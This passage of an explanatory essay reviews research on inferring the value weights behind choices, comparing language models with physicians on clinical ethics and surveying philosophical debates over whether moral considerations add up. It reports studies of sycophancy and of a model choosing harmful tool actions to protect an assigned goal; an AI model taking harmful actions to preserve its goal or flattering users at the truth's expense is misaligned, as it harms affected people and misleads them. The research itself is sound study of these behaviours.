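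The shares also depend on how noisy the answers are. A physician with the same exchange rates as the pooled panel but half the noise would have weights twice as large, and autonomy's share would rise from 44% to 61%. Pooling shrinks the weights and lowers autonomy's share, because disagreement between physicians is treated as noise. When Chandak and colleagues estimated weights for the individual physicians and the group jointly, the group's share for autonomy was 55.8%.

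### Divided physicians and consistent models

In 24 of the 50 cases, at most 70% of the physicians agreed on a recommendation. The typical model, however, gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent in the cases that divided the physicians. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, ten of the models still recommended one of the two options 99% of the time.

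This consistency does not depend much on wording. In a test of three models, rerunning the original text changed 3% of the answers, and paraphrasing the parts of a case that bear on values changed fewer than 9%. Reversing those parts, for example by switching which treatment the patient wanted, changed 23%.

The models usually mentioned principles on both sides before recommending an option. But a patient who asks the same model again will probably get the same recommendation, whereas a second doctor might well disagree with the first. If a hospital relied on one model, its patients would lose much of the variation in judgment they would get from different doctors.

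Given this consistency, the calculated 76% for GPT-5.2 probably means that the model would choose the option with these tags in about three-quarters of such cases, not that it recommends the hold in three conversations out of four. It would probably give the same answer nearly every time it was asked about any one case. In the remaining quarter of cases, details that the tags leave out would lead it to choose differently.

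Four models (GPT-5.2, Kimi K2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro) were further from the pooled physician profile than 95% of individual physicians were. Their shares for autonomy ranged from 6.1% to 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the pooled physicians. All 12 models had a lower autonomy share than the pooled physicians, and six had a lower one than any single physician. The physicians came mainly from academic medical centres and volunteered their time, so they may not represent American doctors.

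Chandak and colleagues also tested whether each decision-maker's four weights could be equal, and rejected equality for 10 of the 12 models and 11 of the 25 physicians. The test counts a model's ten answers to a case as ten separate pieces of evidence, although they are nearly always identical, so it detects unequal weights more easily in a model than in a physician, who answers each case once. The higher rejection rate therefore doesn't show that models have stronger priorities.

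### What happened when physicians re-tagged the cases

The main weakness of VALUEPRISM is that the weights depend on the tags. Eight physicians retagged all the cases without seeing the original tags. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59% of the tags on average, and most of their disagreements were about whether a recommendation affected a principle at all. Chandak and colleagues replaced the 38 of 400 original tags for which a majority of raters agreed on a different tag, then refitted the weights to the same choices. The full order of the four principles stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, and the top principle stayed the same for only 6.

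Some of these changes matter little. The shares for Mistral Large all lie between 21% and 33%, so a small change in the weights can reorder them. But changing fewer than 10% of the tags changed the inferred top priority for half the models, so the method can't reliably identify what any one model values most.

The comparison with physicians changed less, probably because the new tags shifted the physicians' weights too. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the panel, and Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large the closest. We can therefore be more confident that GPT-5.2 differs from these physicians than that it ranks justice above nonmaleficence.

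The tags also don't record how much is at stake. Overruling a patient for an hour and overruling them for life can both score −1 on autonomy, so a model's low weight on autonomy may mean only that it treated the threat in these cases as slight.

### Informing, pleasing and appearing kind

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used features that come with a numerical scale. The study gave models a problem much like the one about the manuscript, in which someone who has baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The expert privately rates the cake from one to five stars and chooses among eight replies: four descriptions and their negations.

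The weighted sum comes from a 2020 study of human politeness by Yoon and colleagues and has three features:

- *Informing* is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the true rating after hearing the reply.
- *Pleasing* is the number of stars that the listener expects after hearing it.
- *Presentation* measures how well the reply makes the speaker look the way they want to look. The speaker wants the listener to infer a certain balance between informing and pleasing, and the score is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers it.

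To see how the first two work, suppose the cake deserves one star and Ana, Ben and Cleo don't care how they come across. They give informing the same weights they gave honesty (0.7, 0.3 and 0.5) and put the rest on pleasing. The listener's reactions in this table are invented.

| Reply | Listener's probability of one star | Stars the listener expects | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
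| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| "Not amazing" | 30% | 2.3 | −0.15 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| "Amazing" | 1% | 4.8 | −1.78 | 1.98 | 0.10 |

Ana says the cake is terrible, Ben says it is amazing, and Cleo says it is not amazing. A fourth person who doesn't care how the baker feels might still give Cleo's answer to look both honest and considerate.

Yoon and colleagues asked people to be informative, kind, or both. People asked to be both often used indirect replies such as "not amazing" about bad work. The weight on presentation was 0.62 for people trying to be informative, 0.54 for those trying to be both and 0.44 for those trying to be kind. The balance they wanted to project, on a scale from 0 (wholly kind) to 1 (wholly informative), was 0.49, 0.36 and 0.37 in the same order.

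Murthy and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 without extra reasoning. They also tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a low or medium reasoning budget. (In their results, they call the Claude model without reasoning Sonnet 3.5.) All three companies have since released newer models, including the ones in the clinical study, so these results describe an earlier generation.

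A low reasoning budget moved the projected balance about 0.23 towards informing, and a medium budget had about the same effect. The weight on informing also rose for the Anthropic and OpenAI models but not for Google's. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because the OpenAI and Google comparisons are between different models.

Telling a model to be informative, kind or both changed its weights in similar ways across the three companies' models, and by much more than the same instructions changed people's weights. The weights predicted held-out answers with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights chosen at random. This is evidence that they capture something about the answers, but random weights are a weak baseline.

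### Sycophancy and training

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. Murthy and colleagues expected it to produce a high weight on presentation, low weights on informing and on actually pleasing the listener, and a projected balance close to kindness, as in a speaker who mainly wants to look kind. They found this pattern when they told models to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, and the sharpest change came when they added a small reasoning budget.

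This supports the idea only weakly, because the models were following an instruction to please. Murthy and colleagues suggest testing models that developers have deliberately trained to be sycophantic. The weight on pleasing may also be hard to separate from the weight on looking kind, since either could lead a model to praise a bad cake. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can be hard to infer reliably with such a complex model of speech.

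To see how training affects the weights, the study further trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on two preference datasets with two algorithms. One dataset, UltraFeedback, rewards following instructions and telling the truth. The other, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, puts more emphasis on being harmless. Training on UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on informing, and training on HH-RLHF led to a higher weight on pleasing.

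Most of the change in the weights happened in the first quarter of training, and the starting model had a more lasting influence than the dataset or the algorithm. After the same training, Qwen still had a higher weight on informing and a lower weight on presentation than Llama. A developer who wants a particular trade-off may therefore have to consider the base model as well as the feedback. But Murthy and colleagues trained on each dataset only once at this stage, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

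### Stability across versions, questions and roles

If these weights are stable properties of a model, they should predict its choices in other settings, but they shouldn't be expected to carry over to the next version. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its share for autonomy was 12.0%, about twice GPT-5.2's, and its share for justice was less than half of GPT-5.2's. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. These changes brought the newer model just inside the range that covers 95% of the physicians.

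Priorities can also shift within one version when the questions change. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The models first filled in a questionnaire about the values in the abstract, then answered questions about concrete conflicts, such as whether a government should monitor all communications to prevent terrorism. GPT-4o rated how strongly each response expressed a value.

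Benevolence and tradition ranked higher in the concrete conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models. Conformity and power fell for nine models, and universalism, which includes concern for all people and for nature, fell for eight. Using the questionnaire to predict how these models resolve conflicts would therefore lead to systematic mistakes.

Telling a model to argue for one side had a larger effect. For 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, responses expressed the value most strongly when the assigned role favoured it, less strongly with no role, and least strongly when the role opposed it. In a further test, when two models were told to treat a given value as the supreme principle, that value came first every time, even when it was power or pleasure.

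These results don't show that the models' values changed. A model that argues for surveillance in the role of a security official may be doing what the prompt asks, just as a lawyer may argue for a client without changing values. One could represent this by adding "does what the prompt asks" as a feature with a large weight. The weights might then be stable, but we would need to know the prompt to predict the model's choice.

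Some priorities did persist despite instructions. When Zhang and colleagues invited criticism of a value, every model's responses remained neutral or favourable on average towards self-direction and universalism, but became unfavourable towards power, conformity and four other values. Under time pressure and with compromise forbidden, ratings for security rose for all ten models and ratings for pleasure fell. Like questionnaire scores, these ratings don't measure trade-offs, so they are only indirect evidence about weights.

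### Short answers, long answers and actions

Most tests ask for a short answer, although people often use models to write something longer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared short answers with longer writing in five families of small open models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For short answers, the models chose between two actions in everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose a health condition. Each action came with a list of values. Nair and Wang inferred the strength of each value with a method designed for rating players in team games, treating the values behind the chosen action as the winning team.

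For long answers, the models gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with the most important first, and values that appeared earlier counted as stronger. The resulting priorities correlated only weakly with those from short answers. Priorities from lists of five arguments matched those from longer lists poorly, though lists of 10 and 20 agreed better with each other. Further training to follow human preferences improved consistency only modestly.

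The measures may explain part of the mismatch. The order in which someone lists arguments is different evidence from the action they choose, and some estimates are probably noisy because the dataset has 301 values. Even so, the study shows that in these models, priorities inferred from one format poorly predict those in the other.

A short answer can predict an action very well in a narrower setting. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in conflicts where it could preserve a goal only by doing something harmful. The model first chose harm or refusal by answering with a single letter, then selected one of two software tools to carry out its decision. It used the harmful tool about 98% of the time after choosing harm and about 3% of the time after choosing refusal.

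When Jaipersaud and Creager placed 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenarios with realistic detail, the model became more inclined to refuse, but the conflicts stayed in roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.69). The model chose harm more often when it had to select from a list of tools (74% of responses) than when it described its next action in a sentence (48%).

In the most realistic version, the model had to find the relevant facts in a simulated mailbox, and it took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs. This low rate does not establish a high weight on avoiding harm, because in 84% of runs the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. Like John on the train, it may not have recognized what was at stake.

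### Whether importance and severity add up

Jaipersaud and Creager also checked whether the importance of a goal and the severity of a harm combine by simple addition. They asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be worse to commit, and used the answers to place 14 goals and 18 harms on two separate scales. Pairing every goal with every harm gave 252 conflicts. They then tested the formula

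lead of the harmful action = a + b × (importance of the goal) − c × (severity of the harm)

where a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. They measured the lead from the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers.

If the formula is right, changing the goal changes the lead by the same amount whatever the harm, but the effect on behaviour can be very different. Suppose a more important goal raises the lead by 3. For a mild harm, the lead might rise from −1 to 2, which raises the chance of harm from 27% to 88%. For a severe harm, it might rise from −6 to −3, which raises the chance only from 0.2% to about 5%.

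The formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts not used to fit it. Importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. The formula did almost as well when the researchers withheld every conflict involving a particular goal or harm. This test is demanding because the comparisons behind the two scales never paired a goal with a harm.

Letting the effect of importance depend on severity raised the share of variation explained only slightly, to 59%. An additive formula that gave each goal and each harm its own effect explained 81%, so most of what the simple formula missed was still additive but specific to particular goals and harms. Letting those individual effects interact raised the share to 89%, accounting for about two-fifths of the remaining variation. The two factors therefore combine mostly, but not entirely, by addition in this model.

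These results come from one model giving single-letter answers. The data also contain only two kinds of consideration, a goal and a harm, so they can't show whether honesty, loyalty and fairness would add up in the same way.

### Shared value directions inside models

If a model's responses to different value conflicts have a common source, that source may be detectable in the model's internal activity. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked for it in five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other, such as a request for help removing a wasp nest, where being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. They told the model which value to put first and used another language model, Kimi K2.6, to judge how well the response preserved each one.

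In the simplest version of Che and Wu's method, the model's internal state has a position z on a single axis, and each value has a fixed number called a *loading*. The predicted lead of one value over another is the difference between their loadings, multiplied by z. Suppose privacy has a loading of 0.4, honesty 0.3 and helpfulness −0.7. At z = 1, privacy leads honesty by 0.1 and honesty leads helpfulness by 1.0, so privacy leads helpfulness by 1.1. Che and Wu can therefore predict the outcome for a pair of values after learning only from other pairs.

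Loadings differ from weights because they describe how the conflicts are related to one another, while z depends on the particular request and response. At z = −1, for example, all three leads reverse and helpfulness comes first. A model could therefore have the same loadings in every conversation without having fixed priorities.

Che and Wu measured how well these predictions ranked responses by which value each response preserved, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For pairs left out of the fit, the five models' average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. Predictions were best for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy, where they did nearly as well as a method trained on the pair itself. They were weaker for conflicts between protective values such as privacy and fairness. The axis seems to represent mainly a general contrast between protecting people and doing what they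 want.

In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, moving the internal state from one side of this axis to the other also shifted the judged balance between two values in the model's behavior, by an average of 43 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Directions fitted to each particular pair of values shifted it by 59 points, and random directions by 3. All eight pairs shifted the intended way, though the effect was small for honesty against wellbeing.

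The method can also get the order of two values wrong when its data contain few conflicts involving them. With only ten pairs, it placed honesty and privacy in the opposite order to the one Che and Wu found when they studied that pair directly. Adding six more pairs helped. For fairness against privacy, the relevant direction in two of the models was almost unrelated to the shared axis, so even the right order would have been little use for prediction. All the requests were written for the study, and the steering experiment used one layer of one model. The experiment shows that activity along the axis can influence a choice, but not that the model normally chooses this way.

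## Whether moral considerations add up

Nearly every calculation so far has assumed *additivity*, meaning that each feature contributes to the total independently of the others. With Ana's weights, one more point of honesty adds 0.7 to a reply's total, whether the reply is gentle or brutal. Goals and harms combined roughly additively in the language model that Jaipersaud and Creager studied, but considerations such as consent and loyalty may not combine that way.

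Let V(x, y) be the value of an outcome that scores x on one feature and y on another. Additivity requires that, for any scores,

V(x′, y) − V(x, y) = V(x′, y′) − V(x, y′)

Each side is the difference made by moving the first feature from x to x′, with the second feature held at y on the left and at y′ on the right. If the two sides ever differ, the features *interact*. With more than two features, the difference each one makes must not depend on the scores on any of the others.

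Contributions still add up when a feature is measured on a curved scale, like the square-root scale in the clumsy hedge example. The value of an extra point of comfort then depends on how much comfort there already is, but not on honesty, so the curve is not an interaction between features.

Rescaling the total can remove some real interactions between considerations. Suppose someone ranks replies by multiplying honesty by comfort, with all scores above zero. An extra point of honesty then adds 2 to the total when comfort is 2, and 8 when comfort is 8. But adding the logarithms of honesty and comfort gives exactly the same ranking, so an additive model can predict all her choices when the outcomes are certain. Rescaling can't remove an interaction that makes the same change an improvement in one context and a loss in another, because no rescaling that preserves the order of the totals can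 turn a loss into a gain.

### Independence conditions

In multi-attribute utility theory, analysts ask about a person's preferences to check whether a sum is suitable. When outcomes are certain, the main condition is *preferential independence*, which means that the person's trade-offs among some of the features don't depend on the levels of the rest. If Ana would give up 2.3 points of comfort for a point of honesty when her reply will help the friend improve the draft, she must accept the same trade when it won't. If this holds for every group of features, at least three features matter, and the scales have no gaps, then some sum of separate scores reproduces her ranking. With only two features, the analyst must also check whether the trade-offs at different levels are consistent with each other.

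Schwarz's *Is value additive?* relies on a similar condition, *separability*. If replacing one component of an outcome makes the whole better, the same replacement must make any other outcome better too. Given some technical assumptions, separability guarantees that an additive representation exists. A reader of Schwarz's post questioned one of these assumptions, which is roughly that a feature can be adjusted to reach any value between two values it already produces. If the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, the possible values fall into two separate ranges, and no adjustment produces a value between them. Schwarz accepted that the assumption might fail but doubted that this was a serious problem.

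Applying an additive model to gambles requires a stronger condition, *additive independence*. Under this condition, a person's preferences can depend on the probability of each score on each feature, but not on which scores occur together. Suppose one coin toss produces a reply at (10, 10) or (0, 0), and another produces (10, 0) or (0, 10). Both give an even chance of 10 or 0 on each feature, so an additive person is indifferent between them, whatever the weights. Someone who wants to avoid a reply that is neither honest nor kind will prefer the second toss. She violates additive independence even if she ranks replies with known scores exactly as Ana does.

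### Wedgwood's theorem

The independence conditions describe when a sum fits someone's preferences, without implying that the preferences should meet them. Wedgwood, in *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, argues that reasons for action must combine by addition. He adapts Harsanyi's theorem about a society and its members, putting values such as fidelity and self-interest in the place of the members. The argument has four main premises:

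- **Reasons come from values.** A reason for an action is a fact that makes the action good in some respect, such as its being the keeping of a promise.
- **Goodness is comparative.** An action is good in some respect if it is better in that respect than the relevant alternatives.
- **Values are measurable.** Each value, and the overall amount of reason for an action, has a scale on which differences are meaningful, as they are for temperature. The score of an uncertain prospect is the average of its possible scores, weighted by probability, and all the scales use the same probabilities.
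- **Agreement among the values is decisive.** If every value favours two actions equally strongly, there is equal reason for both. If every value favours one action at least as strongly as another, and some value favours it more strongly, there is more reason for the first.

Wedgwood calls the two parts of the last premise Pareto principles. The conclusion is that the overall amount of reason for an action is a weighted sum of how strongly each value favours it, with positive weights.

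The two coin tosses illustrate why these premises lead to addition. Honesty favours both tosses equally, and so does comfort, so there must be equal reason overall for both. Since the overall score of each toss is the average of its two possible results,

V(10, 10) + V(0, 0) = V(10, 0) + V(0, 10)

This is the equation for additivity, rearranged. The same argument works for any other scores.

Wedgwood wants the premises to allow reasonable caution about risk. Like Keeney with the surviving fish, he applies a nonlinear function to the feature before adding it to the sum. The strength with which well-being favours an option can then grow more slowly than well-being itself.

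He also accepts that reasonable people can weight values differently. The values have no common scale, so the weights express the agent's judgment of their relative importance. A saintly person may give moral values unusually heavy weight relative to self-interest without being wiser than someone who gives them less.

A critic of additivity can accept that reasons come from values and that goodness is comparative. Denying that values are measurable would block the proof, but it would cast doubt on all precise weights without explaining why some features interact. The critic does better to deny the first Pareto principle. Even if two prospects are equally good with respect to each value, one may be better overall because of which scores occur together. For example, someone who thinks honesty is worth having only when it comes with kindness will prefer a toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) to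 a toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). A defender can reply that this person has a third value, the combination of honesty and kindness, and that the first toss is better with respect to it.

### Consent and surgery

Suppose an operation would relieve a patient's chronic pain. The table gives invented values for the four possible cases.

| | Patient consents | Patient does not consent |
|---|---|---|
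| Operation | 20 | −80 |
| No operation | 0 | 0 |

Consent makes a difference of 100 if the surgeon cuts the patient open and none if nobody is cut, so a single weight on consent would have to be both 100 and 0. Similarly, the weight on cutting would have to be 20 for the patient who consents and −80 for the one who doesn't.

The failure also affects choices. When the surgeon decides whether to operate on a given patient, consent is the same under both options, so it cancels out of the difference between them. A surgeon with separate fixed weights on cutting and consent must therefore operate on both patients or on neither. The closest additive approximation to the table, measured by squared error, misses every entry by 25. In this approximation, operating with consent has a value of −5 and leaving the same patient alone has a value of 25, so the surgeon would never operate.

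Comparing two gambles shows which premise fails. The first has an even chance of an operation with consent or neither operation nor consent. The second has an even chance of an operation without consent or consent without an operation. Both gambles have a 50% chance of an operation and a 50% chance of consent. If cutting and consent were the values in Wedgwood's premises, the gambles would have to be equally good, but the first is worth 10 and the second is worth −40.

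Wedgwood can answer that cutting and consent are plain facts, which together determine how the operation scores on a value such as respect for the patient's rights. He allows facts to combine in complicated ways to determine such a score. For instance, whether breaking a promise counts as infidelity depends on whether someone extracted the promise by force and whether keeping it was possible.

He also allows for two kinds of variation in how values count, without claiming that either occurs. A value may stop counting altogether, as family loyalty perhaps does when an official awards government contracts. The weights may also change with the options and with the other values at stake. If they do, each situation still has a weighted sum, but the weights are not guaranteed to be the same in every situation. We assumed they were the same when we used Ana's weights from the manuscript to predict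 what she would say about a conference talk. The theorem therefore supports lasting weights less than it supports addition within a single choice.

### Arguments from paired cases

Moral philosophers often test a factor by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. Campbell Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, describes a pair by James Rachels. In one, a man sets out to drown his innocent cousin and does so. In the other, a man sets out to do the same but finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The two men seem equally bad. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself, and so can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

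Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that arguments from paired cases assume additivity. The pair may show that a would-be murderer who kills acts no worse than one who lets his victim die. That conclusion extends to a doctor with a dying patient only if the difference between killing and letting die has the same effect in every setting.

Suppose two people are sitting in a waiting room, and only one has consented to an operation. If nobody operates on either of them, neither situation is morally worse. It would clearly be wrong to conclude from this that consent makes no difference when a surgeon does operate.

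Kagan separates two assumptions behind the simple picture of weighing. One is that the sum of the contributions determines an act's moral status. The other is that no factor changes the size or direction of another's contribution. Rejecting either makes room for interactions, and in the surgery case the same formula can represent both ways of doing so:

V = −80 × cut + 100 × cut × consent

Here "cut" and "consent" are 1 if present and 0 if absent. We can read the second term as an effect of the combination, not of either factor alone, or we can say that consent changes the weight on cutting from −80 to 20. Both readings give the same total in all four cases, so we can't tell from the surgeon's choices which is right.

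Paired cases are still useful. Rachels's drowning cases count against the view that killing is always worse than letting die, though they can't establish that killing is never worse.

The same caution applies to measuring weights with questions that vary only one or two features, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do. If the features interact, the answers depend on the levels the questioner chooses for the features held fixed. Repeating a question with those features at several levels would reveal this dependence.

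### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, argues that addition fails even when the reasons all seem to support the same conclusion. In the version of additivity he attacks, each factor counts as 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. We multiply each number by the factor's weight and add the results. On a strict threshold, an agent ought to act if the total is above zero, and on a weak threshold a total of exactly zero is also enough.

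Suppose you promised your grandmother that you would give money to homeless people if you could afford it, and you now pass someone in need. Keeling calls this a *disjunctive* case, because the promise and kindness are each a sufficient reason to give. In a *conjunctive* case, the agent needs both reasons. For example, suppose a court asks you to affirm that you saw the defendant plotting against the state. Keeling thinks you should do so only if it would be both honest, because you really saw it, and just, because the state is legitimate.

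Let the two weights be w₁ and w₂. If only the first factor is present, the total is w₁ − w₂, and if only the second is present, it is w₂ − w₁. These totals are negatives of each other, so they can't both be positive or both be negative. In the disjunctive case, the agent should act in both situations, so both totals must be zero and zero must be enough for action. In the conjunctive case, the agent should act in neither, so both totals must again be zero, but zero must not be enough, which means no single threshold works for both cases.

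Keeling considers four ways out and rejects them all:

- **Using a different threshold in each kind of case.** Something other than the weights would then help to determine what we ought to do. Ranking the factors wouldn't tell us which threshold to use, because the same two can appear in both kinds of case. Honesty and justice are both necessary in court. But suppose an examiner has given you your friend's high mark by mistake, and your friend is in tears over your low one. Either honesty or justice is enough reason to tell your friend.
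- **Adding a constant to the total.** Conjunctive cases need a negative constant and disjunctive cases a positive one, and Keeling sees nothing in ordinary deliberation that corresponds to it.
- **Giving the weights as ranges.** Suppose both weights lie somewhere between 0.5 and 1. If the agent should act when any weights in the ranges favour acting, one factor is enough. If all of them must favour it, the agent needs both factors. The choice between these rules brings back the dilemma.
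- **Counting an absent factor as 0.** With a strict threshold, this works for disjunctive cases. In a conjunctive case neither factor is enough alone, so neither weight can be above zero, and then their sum can't be either.

The constant is easier to defend than Keeling suggests. In our model, an option competes with an alternative that has its own total. Suppose keeping a promise and being kind are each worth 10 as reasons to give, and an absent factor counts as 0. Either reason is enough if the burden of giving counts as 5 against it, but you need both if the burden counts as 15. This burden enters the sum as a negative constant, and people do think about it. Keeling restricts his proof to cases where such background considerations balance exactly, which must be rare outside examples.

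His factors are also either present or absent, while features such as honesty come in degrees. In court, a statement might score 10 on honesty if true and −20 if false, and 10 on justice if just and −20 if unjust. With equal weights of 1 and silence scored at 0, a statement that is only true or only just totals −10, and one that is both totals 20, so you should speak only if the statement is both. The dilemma is therefore a serious problem for sums of yes-or-no factors that include no other considerations, but much less of a problem for weighted sums in general.

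Keeling discusses a case that is harder for an additive view to handle, though he thinks defenders of the view can explain it away. A bomb will go off if two switches are in opposite positions. Both are up now, and two villains each plan to flip a different one. We ought to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, but not if both do. On the additive view, if either villain's success alone raises the total above the threshold for panic, both together must raise it further, and adding a constant doesn't help. Defenders can answer that the villains' success is only a *derivative* reason to panic. The ultimate reason is that the bomb will go off, and only ultimate reasons need to add up.

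We can also miss an interaction if we look only at yes-or-no verdicts. If consent has a weight of 1, cutting has a weight of −1, and an outcome counts as wrong when its total is below zero, then only cutting without consent is wrong, which is the correct verdict. We see the interaction between cutting and consent only when we ask how good or bad the outcomes are, or whether the surgeon should operate on a particular patient.

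### Weights that depend on context

Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, keeps addition but lets context change the weights first. A consideration has a *default weight* apart from any context and an *embedded weight* in a particular one. The context can disable, enable, strengthen or weaken a reason. We then add the embedded weights.

In the surgery case, we could give cutting into someone's body a default weight of −100 and relieving their pain a weight of 20. Without consent, the total is −80. Consent disables the reason against cutting, so that weight becomes 0 and the total is 20. Consent has no weight of its own, so it adds nothing when there is no operation.

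Tucker points out that physical weight also depends on context, since a phone weighs less in space than on Earth. We also can't find the combined weight of a phone and its processor by adding their separate weights, because the processor is already part of the phone. Similarly, the fact that a shot would cause pain and the fact that it would cause severe pain are both reasons not to fire, but adding them would count some of the pain twice.

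Avoiding this sort of mistake removes some apparent interactions. In John Horty's example, a runner has a reason to stay at home when it is hot and another when it rains, but a weaker reason when it is both hot and rainy, because the rain cools him. According to Tucker, heat and rain matter here only because they make the run unpleasant, so if we count the unpleasantness once, no interaction remains to be explained. Wedgwood gives a similar answer based on how unpleasant the runner should expect the run to be.

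Moral considerations can also interact without double counting. Suppose helping Bert alone is worth 10, helping Ernie alone is worth 10, and helping both is worth 18, even though their benefits don't overlap. Tucker says that each benefit reduces the other's value to 9, which gives a total of 18.

Dalia Drai objects that such adjustments could explain away any counterexample to addition. Tucker replies that we infer default weights from their effects in many cases taken together, as scientists infer the behaviour of electrons. If his marriage strengthens his reason to save his wife when the alternative is to save two strangers, it should affect his reasons in a wide range of other cases too.

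This reply is good but limited. The total of 18 fits 10 + 8 as well as 9 + 9, but a general rule for weakening benefits would also predict the value of helping three people, and we could check that prediction. However, the reply gives up the idea that w describes a person completely. Two surgeons could have the same default weights and disagree about whether consent disables the reason against cutting. We would also need to know how each surgeon's weights respond to context.

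### Combined features

The surgery case also fits a sum with constant weights if we choose a different feature. If "cut" has a weight of 20 and "cut without consent" has a weight of −100, an operation with consent totals 20, an operation without consent totals −80, and no operation totals 0. Consent affects the total only through the combined feature.

Schwarz recommends this kind of revision whenever addition appears to fail. He likes cycling and he likes listening to music, but he dislikes doing both at once. He explains that he also cares about being able to concentrate on what he is doing, which the original list left out. In an example attributed to Kant, happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Schwarz treats this the same way, since presumably it also matters that people get what they deserve. He regards additivity as a rule for organizing our thinking about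 value, so if the features don't add up, he concludes that we haven't yet found the right ones.

A suitable set of features always exists. Campbell Brown proves this for descriptions of outcomes, where the parts of a complete description are less specific descriptions that are also true of the outcome. We can start with any values for the complete outcomes and solve a set of linear equations for the values of the parts. For the three outcomes that matter in the surgery case, his method gives these results:

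| Feature | Value | Operation with consent | Operation without consent | No operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is an operation | −30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| There is no operation without consent | 50 | Yes | No | Yes |
| There is no operation with consent | −50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 20 | −80 | 0 |

The totals are right, but hardly anyone would give these numbers as their reasons. An objector could say that the values of the parts should explain the value of the whole, so working backwards is cheating. Campbell Brown replies that he is asking only whether additivity restricts the values of complete outcomes, and that the explanatory view is implausible anyway, because the most basic parts are the least informative descriptions. He concludes that additivity is insignificant for descriptions of this kind but significant for things whose parts can exist separately. For example, a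 painting can be good because its two halves contrast, though neither half has any contrast on its own.

### Rewards that exclude almost nothing

In their work on verifying robots' values, Brown and colleagues allowed a feature to be any function of the state. Under that definition, the reward itself can be the only feature, with a weight of 1, so the claim that someone's values are a weighted sum excludes almost nothing. It does exclude special cases such as lexical priority, in which no amount of a lower value outweighs any loss of a higher one.

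We could also give every possible state its own yes-or-no feature, whose weight is the value of that state. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 states, which require 1,024 weights. Knowing someone's weight for one state would not help us predict their choices in another. The original model was useful because a few weights applied to many new cases, and that advantage disappears as we add combined features without limit.

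The weights also become harder to interpret, as they do when a program learns the features. Cutting has a weight of −80 in the first surgery formula and 20 in the version with "cut without consent", so we can't tell from the surgeon's choices whether cutting in itself counts for or against an operation.

Combined features can hide a moral disagreement. Suppose two surgeons, Hana and Omar, both think relieving the patient's pain is worth 20. Hana refuses to operate without consent, but Omar doesn't mind doing so. If we use the feature "cut without consent", they agree that an unwanted operation has it, but Hana's weight is −100 and Omar's is 0. If we use "wrongful injury" instead, both may give it a weight of −10, but Hana scores the unwanted operation 10 on it and Omar scores it 0. Their weight vectors are then identical, and their disagreement about consent appears only in how they score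 the operation.

Weights can explain a disagreement only if both sides score the features in the same way. Combined features can meet this condition, since Hana and Omar can agree on whether a patient consented and whether anyone operated. But a researcher should keep the list of features short and test it on choices that did not influence which features were included. Otherwise the model may fit well only because the researcher was free to add features.

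### A neural network and the Moral Machine data

Such a test is possible with data from the Moral Machine, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, analysed 12,478,340 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted several weighted sums to 80% of the data and used them to predict the rest. A sum that gave every character the same weight predicted 57.1% of the decisions correctly, and one that gave each kind of character its own weight predicted 73.2%. Adding penalties for groups that were crossing illegally, and for groups the car could save only by swerving, raised this to 76.3%.

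A neural network that received the same information but could combine it in any way predicted 77.4% of the decisions. It outperformed the weighted sums only when it was trained on more than about 100,000 decisions, so a typical laboratory experiment would have been too small to show its advantage.

The average difference was about one percentage point, but the weighted sum made some large errors. In one dilemma, the car is heading towards a pregnant woman crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. About 78% of respondents saved the woman. The weighted sum predicted 41%, because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the woman's advantage over the cat. The network predicted 80%. Respondents seem to have given the penalties much less weight when the choice was between a person and an animal.

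Agrawal and colleagues then added six features for the kind of contrast in a dilemma, such as humans against animals or old against young. This raised the weighted sum's accuracy to 77.1%, which closed nearly three-quarters of the gap with the network. But we can no longer calculate a group's score without knowing the alternative, because whether a dilemma sets humans against animals depends on both groups.

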